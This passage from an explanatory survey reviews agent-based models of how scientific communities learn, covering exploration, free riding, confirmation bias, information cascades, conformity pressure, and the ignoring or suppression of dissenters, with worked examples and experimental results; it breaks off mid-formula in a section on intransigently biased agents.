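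However, explorers with a fixed ε continue to choose the worse option in a share ε of their rounds, even after everyone has identified the better one. Their average payoff therefore settles at 1 − ε, which is 0.95 for the less exploratory group and 0.65 for the more exploratory one. Variants that lower ε over time avoid most of this loss and come closer to transient diversity.

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far the network results depend on the chosen payoffs. They raised the mean payoff of the better option from 1 to as much as 4 and lowered its standard deviation from 9 to 3, with ε at 0.05 and at 0.35. Either change shrank the difference between the cycle and the complete network, whichever had been ahead. Each round, a researcher tried her chosen option in a batch of 50. With the original payoffs, the batch average falls below zero about 22 per cent of the time, which makes the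 better option look like the worse one. With a mean of 4, this happens in about one batch in a thousand, so misleading results are too rare for the choice of network to matter much. They tried far fewer settings than in their checks of the Bala-Goyal model, with 100 runs at each, but found the same pattern.

A community that relies on exploration also needs someone to explore. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) presents a simple version of this problem to agents built on language models. In each round, an agent either takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an option of unknown value. The option's true value is 24 for every agent in every round, so it yields 16 after the fee. When one agent tries it, any agent observing the trial learns its value.

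Suppose eight such agents each think the arm equally likely to yield 24 or nothing. Trying it yields an expected 12 − 8 = 4, which is 6 less than the safe reward. If the arm does yield 24, each agent can get 6 more in every later round, so the expected gain from learning the arm's value is 3 per agent per round. An agent on her own should try the arm if more than two rounds will follow. In a group, an agent who expects a colleague to try it this round should wait, because she will get the same information without giving up the 6. If all eight wait, nobody learns the arm's value, and the group gives up an expected 24 per round.

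The free rider's advantage can be large. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) measures it in terms of regret, the total payoff a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. A learner who relies on her own trials normally has regret that grows with the logarithm of time, because she can never be certain enough to stop checking. Under mild assumptions, a free rider who watches others explore can keep her regret below a fixed limit however long she continues. If the best choice depends on circumstances, she must see the others' circumstances as well as their rewards.

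The free-riding that Heidhues, Rady and Strack analysed is also common in other economic models. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* lists six papers on groups that experiment with bandits, and free-riding appears in five of them. Another obstacle in real science, according to *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, is that colleagues cannot observe how much risk a researcher took or how hard she worked. They may therefore be unable to tell whether she failed because she took a risk or because she made too little effort, so a community that allocates its own prestige finds it hard to reward risk-taking.

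Stubborn researchers avoid the free-rider problem without meaning to. They test the doubtful option because they think it is the best one, so nobody has to compensate them for what others see as a sacrifice. Zollman defended his short-sighted agents partly by arguing that they behave as selfish people would if each left exploration to the others. He added that tenure, promotion and grants reward current success.

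A researcher may also hold out by waiting before she switches. Suppose the two testers in the group of six drop B only after their credence has been below 0.5 for two rounds running. The chance that work on B has ended is then about 7 per cent after two rounds, compared with 13 per cent after one round if they switch at once, because the second set of 20 pooled trials often cancels the first. But whenever the first results against B were correct, the testers spend an extra round on it.

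Frey and Šešelja's *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018) adds such delays to a modified version of Zollman's later model. The 2020 journal version includes this "rational inertia" along with criticism between scientists, theories whose success changes over time, and a threshold below which scientists treat two theories as equally promising. Gabriel and O'Connor's *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024) cites the work as showing benefits from intransigence similar to those Zollman found. Frey and Šešelja are more guarded in their own conclusion about networks, because whether and how much connectedness affected a community's efficiency depended heavily on the conditions they set.

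### Ignoring unwelcome results

Karl Popper thought science needs "a limited amount of dogmatism", because people cannot see a theory's merits unless somebody defends it tenaciously. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, is a common source of dogmatism. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) tested whether this bias could help a community even when nobody exchanges arguments.

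Their groups had 3 to 11 members, and every member saw everyone's results. As in Zollman's runs, the options succeeded with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.499, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. She always accepted her own results, and she accepted a colleague's with probability λ^t, where λ is the probability she gave that exact result under her current beliefs and t measures her intolerance. At t = 0 she accepted everything. If λ was 0.1, she accepted the result 56 per cent of the time at t = 0.25, 32 per cent at t = 0.5 and 18 per cent at t = 0.75.

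In groups of every size, the more intolerant the researchers were, the more often they agreed on the better option, B. Supporters of B needed more evidence against it before they gave up, so the group was less likely to abandon B before the results showed its advantage. Agreement also took longer. Every group without bias agreed within 10,000 rounds, while at t = 0.75 Gabriel and O'Connor ran the simulation for 30,000 rounds to get more than 95 per cent of groups to agree.

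The acceptance rule rejects more results than the word "bias" suggests, because with 1,000 trials in a batch, even the most likely count of successes has a low probability. The table, calculated from the rule, shows how often a researcher who is practically certain that an option's rate is 0.5 would accept each of three results.

| Intolerance (t) | 500 successes in 1,000 | 470 successes in 1,000 | 5 successes in 10 |
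|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 2% | 35% |

At t = 0.5, she throws away 84 per cent of the results that match her expectations perfectly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the group sharing less, as in Zollman's sparse networks, rather than from anyone favouring agreeable evidence. Gabriel and O'Connor's 2024 paper includes a second version of the model that largely avoids this problem. In it, a researcher decides whether to accept a result by considering only which option it supports and how probable she thinks it is that this option is better. If she is 90 per cent sure of A and t is 0.5, she accepts 95 per cent of the results that favour A and 32 per cent of those that favour B. In this version too, more bias made groups more reliable. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, by Bergerot, Barfuss and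 Romanczuk, also found a benefit in groups of simulated learners who see each other's choices and rewards and give more weight to those that confirm their views.

As with sparse networks, bias helps only when the problem is hard. When Gabriel and O'Connor's worse option succeeds at a rate of 0.475, nearly every group gets the answer right without bias. They expected bias to help more when each batch has only 10 trials, because misleading batches are then more common, but it helped less. Researchers in the model accept small batches much more readily, as the last column of the table shows, so the same t produces less resistance. This result probably reflects the formula more than the effect of scarce data, since few scientists judge a study by the probability of its exact number of successes.

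The benefit disappears when researchers reject unlikely results outright. In a third version from 2024, a researcher discards any result she considers less probable than a fixed threshold. A supporter of A who has come to expect little of B then discards every batch of data in which B does well, so further batches can't change her mind. Groups split into camps that keep exchanging data without changing each other's views. As the threshold rose, groups agreed on either option less often, and at the strictest settings almost every group ended up divided. The share of individuals with the right belief changed little at low thresholds, sometimes rising slightly, and fell at high ones.

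Even the gradual kind of bias lowers a researcher's own expected success. The statistician I. J. Good proved that somebody choosing for herself can expect to do at least as well by using free evidence as by ignoring it. But the biased researcher's colleagues gain from the extra data, so bias is another way to supply the public good of exploration. It is worse than deliberate exploration in one respect, because it keeps alive only the options that somebody already favours. Once everyone prefers A, stubborn researchers will stay with A as firmly as they once stayed with B, whereas an ε-greedy researcher will eventually try B again.

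### Whether "moderate" has a fixed value

Much of this research recommends moderate persistence, but the models measure it in different units. Zollman varies the number of remembered trials, Kummerfeld and Zollman vary the share of rounds a researcher spends on the option she thinks is worse, and Gabriel and O'Connor vary an exponent or a probability threshold. No formula converts one unit into another, and the same number can mean different things even within one model, as t does when the batch size changes.

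The middle of the range is not always best, either. Near Zollman's maximum of 3,000, where the choice of network hardly mattered, groups were slightly less reliable than either a cycle with weak priors or a complete network with extreme ones. In Gabriel and O'Connor's gradual version, reliability rose up to the highest intolerance they reported in 2026. In that version, a bias of any strength counts as "moderate" as long as it never shuts out evidence completely.

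In some models, an intermediate amount of exploration works best, but that amount depends on the environment. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) simulated a forager that chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise follows its best estimate. The ε that earned a single forager the most was higher when a distant reward was more valuable. As that reward moved further away, the best ε rose and then fell.

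The same stubbornness can be moderate for one question and extreme for another. The researcher who began with 1,000 successes and 6,000 failures for B needed about 2.5 million trials of B to change her mind when A's rate was 0.499. If A's rate were 0.4, she would need 18,000. But the larger gap between A and B also takes far less evidence to establish. A gap of 0.1 is twice the standard error after about 100 trials, while a gap of 0.001 takes a million trials to reach that level. She therefore needs two and a half times that amount of data on the harder question and 180 times on the easier one. A community cannot work out in advance how stubborn its members should be, because that depends on the size of the difference they are trying to discover.

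The answer also depends on how long the community can wait. Smaldino and colleagues argue that any mechanism which extends transient diversity improves the solution a group settles on, with exceptions such as problems simple enough for trial and error. They cite James March's model of firms, in which organisations did better when their members adopted the organisation's beliefs more slowly. By this principle, a longer delay is better as long as the group eventually agrees, so any upper limit must come from the harm done by waiting. Gabriel and O'Connor note that groups with the gradual bias can also stay divided for a long time, so the gradual and strict versions would look more alike if they stopped their simulations early.

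These models therefore show the same direction of effect but different sizes. Some resistance to early results helps when the options are hard to tell apart, as long as evidence can still influence everyone. A community that wants this resistance can adjust exploration more easily than belief. It can assign more trials to B when the question proves harder than expected and fewer once the answer is clear, but it cannot tell its members how strongly to hold their opinions.

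## Conformity: how dissent disappears without anyone being persuaded

The simulated researchers described so far always test the option they think best, and their neighbours always see the results. Real researchers often see only what a colleague chose or said, and they may also want to agree with their colleagues. Either of these can leave a group with no visible dissent, even though nobody has produced an argument or result against the dissenters.

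### Four people and a bag of marbles

Economists call it an information cascade when people sensibly follow those who acted before them and set aside their own information. Zollman explains the idea with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private and then tells everyone which colour she thinks is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before her have all announced "red".

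Suppose the bag is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and people put their marbles back. Each red marble doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue marble halves them. The first person announces the colour she drew more of. She says "red" with probability 20/27 if the bag is mostly red and 7/27 if it is mostly blue, so her announcement multiplies the odds on red by 20/7, or about 2.9. Her announcement alone outweighs the fourth person's own draw, which halves the odds.

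The second person reasons the same way and says "red" unless all three of her marbles are blue. Her announcement therefore carries less information and multiplies the odds on red by only 26/19, or about 1.4. The third person's announcement has the same effect. Together the three announcements put the odds on red at 5.3. The fourth person's own draw halves those odds, which leaves a 73 per cent probability of red, so she announces "red".

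Now suppose the first person drew two red marbles and one blue, while each of the other three drew two blue and one red. Seven of the twelve marbles were blue, so anyone who had seen all twelve would put the probability of a mostly blue bag at 80 per cent. Yet all four people announce "red". In Zollman's version, the third person would say "red" whatever she drew. But with these proportions, a person with three blue marbles would say "blue" until five people in a row had said "red", after which everyone would say "red" whatever they drew.

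Nobody is biased or dishonest, and the fourth person sincerely believes that the bag is mostly red. The four medical researchers in Zollman's earlier example shared all their evidence and then stopped producing more, whereas in the marble example new evidence keeps arriving but stays private. The group could recover that evidence if people announced "two blue, one red" instead of a conclusion. It could also correct a mistake if somebody occasionally drew a much larger sample. Zollman notes that the result assumes a limit on how strong one person's evidence can be, and that without this limit groups eventually settle on the correct answer.

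### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory by paying people to guess which of two urns a ball had come from. Each urn was assigned a different colour, and two-thirds of its balls were that colour. Six people guessed in turn, each after seeing one private draw and hearing all the earlier guesses. In 64 per cent of 45 sequences, a cascade formed and lasted to the end, and in another 27 per cent one formed and broke. People whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

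A sequence of six guesses leaves little time for a cascade to break, so Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. Participants earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. Under the standard theory, practically every sequence should end in a cascade that never breaks, but only 25 of the 322 sequences did.

| Balls of the urn's colour | People in the sequence | Sequences | Cascades that never broke | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one | Broken right cascades followed by a wrong one |
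|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| 6 of 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 20.0% | 1.3% |

The last two columns show why breaks help. In 84 per cent of cases, the person who broke a cascade held a draw that contradicted it, so others could infer something about that draw from the break. If the next person's draw also contradicted the cascade, she followed her draw more than half the time. Because draws favour the true urn on average, wrong cascades were more likely than right ones to reverse. However, most broken cascades of either kind formed again.

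A person who breaks a cascade can expect to earn less by doing so. Suppose the first two people truthfully report red draws from the two-thirds urns, and the third draws blue. Red is still correct with probability two-thirds, so saying "blue" costs her 30 cents on average, while everyone after her gains a piece of evidence. Following one's own draw therefore provides the same public good as exploring does in the models of exploration. Zollman reports the same benefit in other experiments, including one by Hung and Plott. They also found that people behaved differently when their pay depended on the majority being right or on matching the others.

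Other habits make cascades worse. According to Zollman's survey, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people give weight to announcements made late in a cascade, although these carry almost no information. They also gave some participants a private draw strong enough to justify breaking the cascade, but those participants did not always break it.

A wrong cascade was also easier to correct in the laboratory than it is in most research, because every participant was given a draw whatever the others had said, so evidence against the cascade kept arriving. When evidence comes only from working on an approach, a cascade in what people choose to work on also stops new evidence about the approaches they neglect.

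### When agreement has a value of its own

Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled researchers who do share their results and still fail to act on them. They took Zollman's later model, in which each researcher keeps a running estimate of each option's success rate, and added a reward for doing what one's neighbours do. If *a* of her neighbours chose A in the last round and *b* chose B, a researcher values the options as follows:

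value of A = k(a − b) + her estimate of A's success rate

value of B = k(b − a) + her estimate of B's success rate

She chooses the option with the higher value, and k is how much agreement matters to her. Subtracting one line from the other shows that she chooses B only if she thinks B's success rate is more than 2k(a − b) higher than A's.

In an example with ten researchers who all see each other's results, the true success rates are 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B. If the other nine choose A, a researcher will choose B only if she estimates that its success rate is more than 18k higher than A's. At k = 0.0005 this threshold is 0.009, so a researcher who has learned the true gap of 0.05 will choose B even if no one else does. Once k exceeds about 0.0028, she will choose A. At k = 0.1 the threshold is 1.8, which no evidence can meet because two success rates cannot differ by more than 1.

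Weatherall and O'Connor ran about 10,000 simulations per setting with these success rates, five trials a round and ten researchers on randomly drawn networks. Without conformity, 96 per cent of communities settled on B. At k = 0.1, 55 per cent settled on B, 44 per cent on A, and 1 per cent stayed split, little better than a coin toss. When they added inferior options, the results were again close to chance. At k = 0.5, communities found the best of three, four and five options 34, 25 and 19 per cent of the time, almost exactly what random choice would give. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 per cent of the time.

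In the same simulations, researchers' actions could be a poor guide to their beliefs. At k = 0.1, all ten researchers chose the same option in 99 per cent of runs, but they all believed the same option was better in only about 16 per cent. In roughly five runs out of six, then, everyone acted alike although at least one researcher thought the other option was better. Weatherall and O'Connor give a possible historical parallel from the 1720s. The physician Charles Maitland had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey and knew the practice worked, but hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues.

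Who exerts the pressure also matters when conformity is strong. At k = 0.1, communities arranged in a cycle chose the better option 87 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a wheel. The network made little difference when conformity was weak (k = 0.0005). In a cycle, a researcher on the border between supporters of A and supporters of B has one neighbour on each side, so the pressures cancel and she decides on the evidence. The central researcher in a wheel influences everyone but also faces the most pressure.

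Tightly knit groups can stay divided from each other indefinitely. Suppose two fully connected groups of six have a single link between them, and one group pursues A while the other pursues B. The A group's linked member sees results for B and learns that B is better. But five of her neighbours choose A and only one chooses B, so for any k above 0.00625 she stays with A. Her five colleagues therefore see only trials of A and never learn that B is better. When k was large enough, between a quarter and a half of simulated communities with this structure ended in a stable split. Splits were more common when the options were hard to tell apart and each round produced little data.

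Conformity did less harm when B was much better than A. It also did less harm when researchers often ignored their neighbours and acted on their own beliefs, because those with accurate beliefs then produced evidence for the rest. In the complete network, high conformity sometimes improved the outcome if researchers also acted on their own beliefs at times, because agreement came more slowly and some researchers kept testing a minority option. In cycle networks, conformity sometimes cut the number of rounds needed to settle on B by a quarter or more, with little loss of accuracy.

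Copying the majority is sometimes sensible. In Zollman's (2010) model, each person receives one piece of evidence and then repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among her neighbours, and in some contexts this conformity makes the group more reliable. If nine people judge independently and each is right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.73. Weatherall and O'Connor think this benefit is real but limited to cases where people have no better way to pool what they know. In their own model, researchers share data directly and keep collecting more, so copying adds little.

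How much weight a researcher must give to her own experiments depends on how outnumbered she is. Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*, simulated researchers on a grid who each have four neighbours. At each step a researcher looks at an experiment with probability ρ, and otherwise treats one neighbour's choice as evidence. Experiments always favour the better theory. If one neighbour supports it and three oppose it, her opinion moves on average by

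ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2

This is positive only when ρ exceeds one-third. In simulations that began with 1 per cent of researchers supporting the better theory, the theory never spread when ρ was below about one-third, and in several runs its few supporters gave it up because they were outnumbered, although every experiment they looked at had favoured it.

### Saying one thing and believing another

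People can also conform in what they say without changing what they believe. *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2019) models a public debate between two positions. In each round, one randomly chosen person receives private evidence and then states a position that everyone hears. Her payoff for a statement is αP + (1 − α)N, where P is the probability she gives to the position, N is the share of her neighbours who have stated it, and α is her concern for truth. Listeners don't know anyone's α, but they know that it varies between people, and they use Bayes' rule to account for this.

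A person states a position when α(2P − 1) + (1 − α)(2N − 1) is above zero, where P is her confidence in the position, N is the share of her neighbours who agree with it, and α is the weight she gives her own judgement. If none of her neighbours agree, she speaks only if P exceeds 1/(2α). With α at 0.6 she must be more than 83 per cent sure, and with α at 0.5 or below she never speaks. If her neighbours are evenly divided, the second term is zero and she says what she thinks.

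One dissenter therefore has much more influence in a sparse network. Suppose ten people form a ring, and nine state the popular view while one disagrees. Each of the dissenter's two neighbours then has one neighbour on each side, so both will say what they believe, however little they care about truth. If all ten are instead neighbours of one another, the dissenter is only one of each person's nine neighbours, and someone with an α of 0.6 must be 76 per cent sure the dissenter is right before she joins in.

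Mohseni and Williams ran 10,000 simulations of 100 rounds at each setting, with up to 20 people. The ring produced the most accurate beliefs, and the star, in which everyone's only neighbour is one central person, always did worst. Near consensus, statements carried the most information in the ring. When opinion was evenly divided, the fully connected network did best, because everyone's neighbours were then evenly split. The most informative statements, which are rare, come from someone who contradicts all her neighbours, because listeners infer that she has strong evidence and cares about truth.

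*Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) models people who average the opinions they hear. In the model, those who misstate their views to fit in have less influence on the group's final opinion. A dissenter who hides her disagreement therefore gives up some of her influence over the majority.

Mohseni and Williams also proved that the communities in their model always reach the truth in the long run, whereas many in Weatherall and O'Connor's model stay wrong permanently. The difference is probably due to where the evidence comes from. In Mohseni and Williams's public debate, people receive new evidence whatever they say, and some care enough about truth to report it. In the Bala-Goyal framework, which Weatherall and O'Connor use, someone who goes along with her colleagues also stops running the trials that could have changed their minds. Conformity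 therefore slows a community down when it affects only what people say, but it can lock in an error when it also affects what they test.

### Mixed groups

If people mainly want to agree with others like themselves, the make-up of a group should affect how much pressure to conform its members feel. Fazelpour and Steel tested this in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* by simulating ten researchers who all see each other's results. The researchers choose between options A and B, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51. Each researcher scores an option by multiplying her estimate of its success rate by 1 − κ, then adding κ times the share of the whole group who belong to her subgroup and chose that option in the last round. Outsiders put no pressure on her, but they count toward the group's total, so a larger proportion of outsiders reduces the pressure from her own subgroup.

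If everyone in a uniform group chose A, a researcher who knows the true gap of 0.01 will switch to B only if κ is below about 0.010. In a group divided five and five, her own side can make up at most half the total, so the limit rises to about 0.020. Consistent with this arithmetic, mixed groups did better than uniform ones in the simulations at low values of κ, and a single outsider was enough for an improvement. At higher values, the two subgroups tended to settle on different options, and uniform groups did better.

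Fazelpour and Steel built the dilution into their formula, so the simulations do not show that it occurs in people. They based it on experiments such as one by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), in which three members of a fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery for five minutes before a newcomer joined them. Groups identified the culprit more often when the newcomer came from a different house, and the advantage was larger when one or two of the original members already shared the newcomer's opinion. Yet groups with a newcomer from another house were less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively. Fazelpour and Steel caution that such experiments rarely have more than a few hundred participants and that people with different identities may also solve problems differently.

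### What one open dissenter changes

The classic evidence on how people respond to a lone dissenter comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several others, all secretly working for Asch, had answered aloud. On 12 of 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Asch reported in 1955 that 123 students went along with them 36.8 per cent of the time on those trials, although people judging alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

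When Asch had one of the others answer correctly, the students made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors fell, to 9 per cent, even when the dissenter chose a line further from the correct one than the majority's choice. When a partner who had been answering correctly joined the majority partway through, errors rose sharply again.

Hundreds of later studies have confirmed the tendency to conform, according to Weatherall and O'Connor, though its strength varies between cultures and individuals. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the line experiment with 210 participants in 2023 and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine found that even a partner whose thick glasses suggested he could hardly see the display reduced conformity, though less than a partner with normal sight did.

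The result suggests that the models understate the effect of a first dissenter. In Weatherall and O'Connor's formula, replacing one of eight unanimous neighbours with a dissenter lowers the pressure by a quarter, from 8k to 6k, whereas a dissenter reduced the errors of Asch's students by about three-quarters. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a small fall in pressure can stop many people from conforming at once. But Fazelpour and Steel point out that, in experiments, conformity does not grow in proportion to the size of the majority and levels off once it is large enough.

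Research questions are harder than Asch's task. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which people conformed less on an easy task when they thought it was important and could earn money for correct answers. On hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more, presumably because they were unsure and relied on others to get the answer right. High stakes may therefore increase conformity in the fields where answers are hardest to check.

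An organisation that lacks dissenters might appoint a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested this in an experiment published in 2001 with Keith Brown and John Rogers. Groups discussed a problem while one member argued against the majority, either from conviction or because the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. In a companion study, people who had heard a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

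Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in 2002 among 201 managers and other employees, who worked in groups of three. Groups usually looked for information that supported the choice they already favoured. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than an assigned devil's advocate did. These studies measured thinking and information-seeking over a single session, so they provide little evidence about assigned *work*, where colleagues can judge the data without judging the researcher's sincerity.

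### Counting dissent that nobody can see

Counting the people who openly disagree can miss both kinds of hidden dissent, and finding each kind takes a different question. An anonymous survey of beliefs would identify Weatherall and O'Connor's silent dissenters, who think B is better but work on A, but not the fourth person at the bag of marbles, who sincerely reports that red is more likely. Recovering her evidence requires asking what she drew, preferably before she hears the others. Neither kind of dissenter would appear in a count of people working on the rejected option, and neither adds to the evidence about it.

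Surveys can also make a community look healthier than it is, because they record private doubts that produce no evidence while everyone works on the prevailing approach. An appointed critic may likewise add visible disagreement without adding any trials.

Hidden dissent can still matter, because it may surface suddenly. Suppose the same ten fully connected researchers, with k at 0.003, have all learned that B is better by 0.05 but still choose A. Each needs a gap of more than 0.054 to switch first, so nobody does. If one of them switches anyway, perhaps because a funder pays her to, the gap the other nine need falls to 0.042, and they all switch in the next round.

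## Exclusion: what follows when dissenters are ignored, defunded or removed

Conformity makes dissenters silence themselves, but a majority can also ignore persistent dissenters' results, end their funding or remove them from the community. In the Bala-Goyal model, ignoring a dissenter cuts the link that carries her results to the others, but she goes on experimenting and may still read theirs. Defunding her stops her experiments but leaves her in contact with the others. Removing her stops her experiments and also cuts the link.

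The majority stops receiving a dissenter's data whether it ignores, defunds or removes her, so it notices a difference only when it wants to reconsider. Suppose B is the better option, everyone thinks its success rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, and a lone dissenter tests it ten times a round. After ten rounds of being ignored, she will have about 60 successes and 40 failures. A colleague whose credence that B is better is 0.1 should raise it above 0.99 after reading these results. If the majority had defunded her at the start, there would be no results to read, though she could resume the work. If it had removed her, it would also have to find someone else willing and able to take up the work.

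The harm from defunding depends on which option loses its supporters. Only trials of B provide information, so a community that defunds the last supporters of A can learn faster by spending their trials on B. If it defunds the last supporter of B, it gets no more information with which to correct its error. In both cases the majority believes it is dropping the worse option.

### When colleagues stop listening

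In the earlier example, six researchers all see each other's results, and two of them start with a credence of 0.60 in B and test it ten times each. Work on B had a 13 per cent chance of ending after one round. Suppose the other five ignore one of the two testers. She still uses both batches, and stops if they contain eight or fewer successes in total. Her colleague counts only his own batch, and stops if it has three or fewer. The chance that both stop falls to 6 per cent, because they no longer decide on the same evidence.

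But the two do not benefit equally. In about 7 per cent of cases she gives up while he continues, and his later results can bring her back. In about 4 per cent he gives up while she continues. The others are then locked in, because none of them will see her results, which are the evidence they need.

In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) simulated this kind of one-sided ignoring in groups of 3 to 18 people choosing between two options, A and B. Members of a dominant group learned only from each other, while members of a marginalised group learned from everyone. Both groups started with random beliefs, so membership had nothing to do with initial opinion. A succeeded at a rate of 0.5, B's rate was set between 0.51 and 0.8, and each person ran 1 to 20 trials a round. At every setting, the marginalised group was more likely than the dominant group to learn that B was better, and it learned this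 sooner. Some runs ended with everyone in the marginalised group convinced of B and everyone in the dominant group on A. The opposite split cannot last, because the marginalised group would keep seeing the dominant group's results with B.

Extra information explains only part of this advantage. Members of the marginalised group see as many results as they would if everyone listened to everyone, yet on all but the easiest problems they did better than a community with full sharing. Members of the dominant group see fewer results, so they are slower to abandon B after an unlucky run, and the marginalised group learns from their persistence. This is the Zollman effect, with most of the benefit going to the ignored group. The marginalised group kept its lead in accuracy even when Wu gave its members fewer contacts than the dominant group, though it lost its lead in speed.

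The community as a whole did worse than it would have with full sharing, agreeing on B less often and taking longer. Ignoring people has the same effect on the dominant group as working without them, and smaller fully connected groups are less reliable. The ignored group's advantage also depends on its access to everyone else's results. If the two groups share nothing, they are two small communities, and Wu notes that the marginalised one may then learn worse.

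When the dominant group merely gave the other group's results less weight, everyone eventually agreed, though more slowly than with full trust. Accuracy varied around the level reached with full trust, and tended to be higher when the discount was heavy and the marginalised group was large. Wu still rejects discounting as a policy, because it is unjust and because people whose results count for little have little reason to keep sharing them. If they stop, the community returns to the worse outcome.

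### Distrust that follows disagreement

Majorities often ignore dissenters because of what they believe. O'Connor and Weatherall modelled researchers who trust a colleague's data less the further his beliefs are from their own. Their rule is a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, and it simplifies neatly. A researcher who reads a colleague's results moves only part of the distance she would move if she trusted him fully:

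fraction of the full move = 1 − m × d, or zero if m × d is above 1

Here d is the difference between their credences, and m is how quickly distrust grows with disagreement.

In one of their examples, Ian has a credence of 0.6 in B and Jill 0.3, and Ian gets seven successes in ten trials. With possible success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Ian's credence rises to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, hers would rise to 0.68. With m at 2, she moves only 40 per cent of the way there, to 0.45. The gap grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so next time she will move only 14 per cent of the way. Had she started at 0.2, she would have reached 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61. At that distance she ignores Ian's evidence completely, and she will keep ignoring it as long as he stays confident.

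The simulated groups had 2 to 20 members, and everyone saw everyone's results. Across all settings, 50 per cent of runs ended with a lasting split, 40 per cent in agreement on B and 10 per cent in agreement on A. A single holdout was enough for a run to count as split. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these shares too seriously because they depend on the settings. When m was 1, a lasting split was impossible, but agreement took two to three times as long as without distrust. Stronger distrust left more people with the wrong belief.

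O'Connor and Weatherall think something similar has happened in research on Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Most physicians believe that symptoms that persist after antibiotics come from earlier damage or other illnesses. A minority believes the infection continues and treats it with long courses of antibiotics. Both sides can read the same studies, but many in the majority regard the minority as quacks, while the minority suspects the majority of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. This might work because, under the formula with m at 2, a reviewer with a credence of 0.6 is close enough to influence both a sceptic at 0.27 and a convinced supporter at 0.99, who ignore each other.

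*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) simulates agents who hold several beliefs and base their trust in one another on all of them together. The agents form factions. A dissenter might therefore lose her audience on one question because of her views on another.

Distrust can also help the whole community, as Fazelpour and Steel found when they simulated two groups who discounted each other's data. Researchers chose between two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, and each ran 1,000 trials a round. With a trust factor of w, they counted an outsider's 1,000 trials as 1,000 × w. Among fully connected researchers, full trust gave the second-worst results, ahead only of near-total distrust (w = 0.005, or five trials). Even groups that counted an outsider's trials as about a dozen did better than fully trusting ones. With w at 0.1, a group of ten overtook a fully trusting group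 in fewer than 200 rounds, but with w at 0.001 it was still behind after 20,000. In sparse networks, distrust helped little, and high levels of it did a lot of harm.

The two kinds of distrust have different effects because they lead people to discount different results. In Fazelpour and Steel's simulation, each group contains supporters of both options and an outsider's results always count for something, so evidence for B keeps arriving, but more slowly. When distrust follows disagreement, people discard the results that could correct them.

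### Blocking publication

When a journal rejects a dissenter's paper, it keeps her results from its readers. Coates (2024), in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, simulated ten scientists who choose between options with success rates of 0.50 and 0.51 and learn of each other's results through a journal. A reviewer objects to a result if it makes the option she prefers look worse than its rival, and the journal rejects a paper when all its reviewers object. The scientists were usually less likely to agree on the better option than when the journal picked papers at random, but they agreed faster when they did. Occasional exploration always led them to the better option under random publication, but not always when reviewers could block the explorers' results.

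The loss of accuracy disappeared if reviewers let everything through for long enough before blocking dissent. The scientists were then as accurate as with random publication and still faster on average, because blocking ended the rare disputes that would have dragged on. Coates thinks this may partly justify a medical journal's decision to stop printing AIDS denial, but adds that such an idealised model cannot show how much evidence is enough. Letting mildly dissenting results through from the start was less useful, because reviewers tolerant enough to restore accuracy no longer made the scientists faster.

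### Dissenters who report false results

The dissenters discussed so far all report their data honestly, which makes exclusion look more harmful than it sometimes is. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds a drug company to a network of doctors. The company tests only its own drug, inflates the results and never changes its position. In the paper's example, the company's drug works for 50 per cent of patients and the better drug for 51 per cent, but the company's trials show its drug working for 53 per cent on average.

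The doctors can never settle on the better drug for good. When all of them use it, the only new data on the company's drug come from the company, so eventually a doctor switches. Her honest trials then help to correct the figures, and doctors return to the better drug until the company's reports win somebody over again. If h doctors are testing the company's drug, the average success rate in all its trials is

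(0.53 + 0.50h) / (1 + h)

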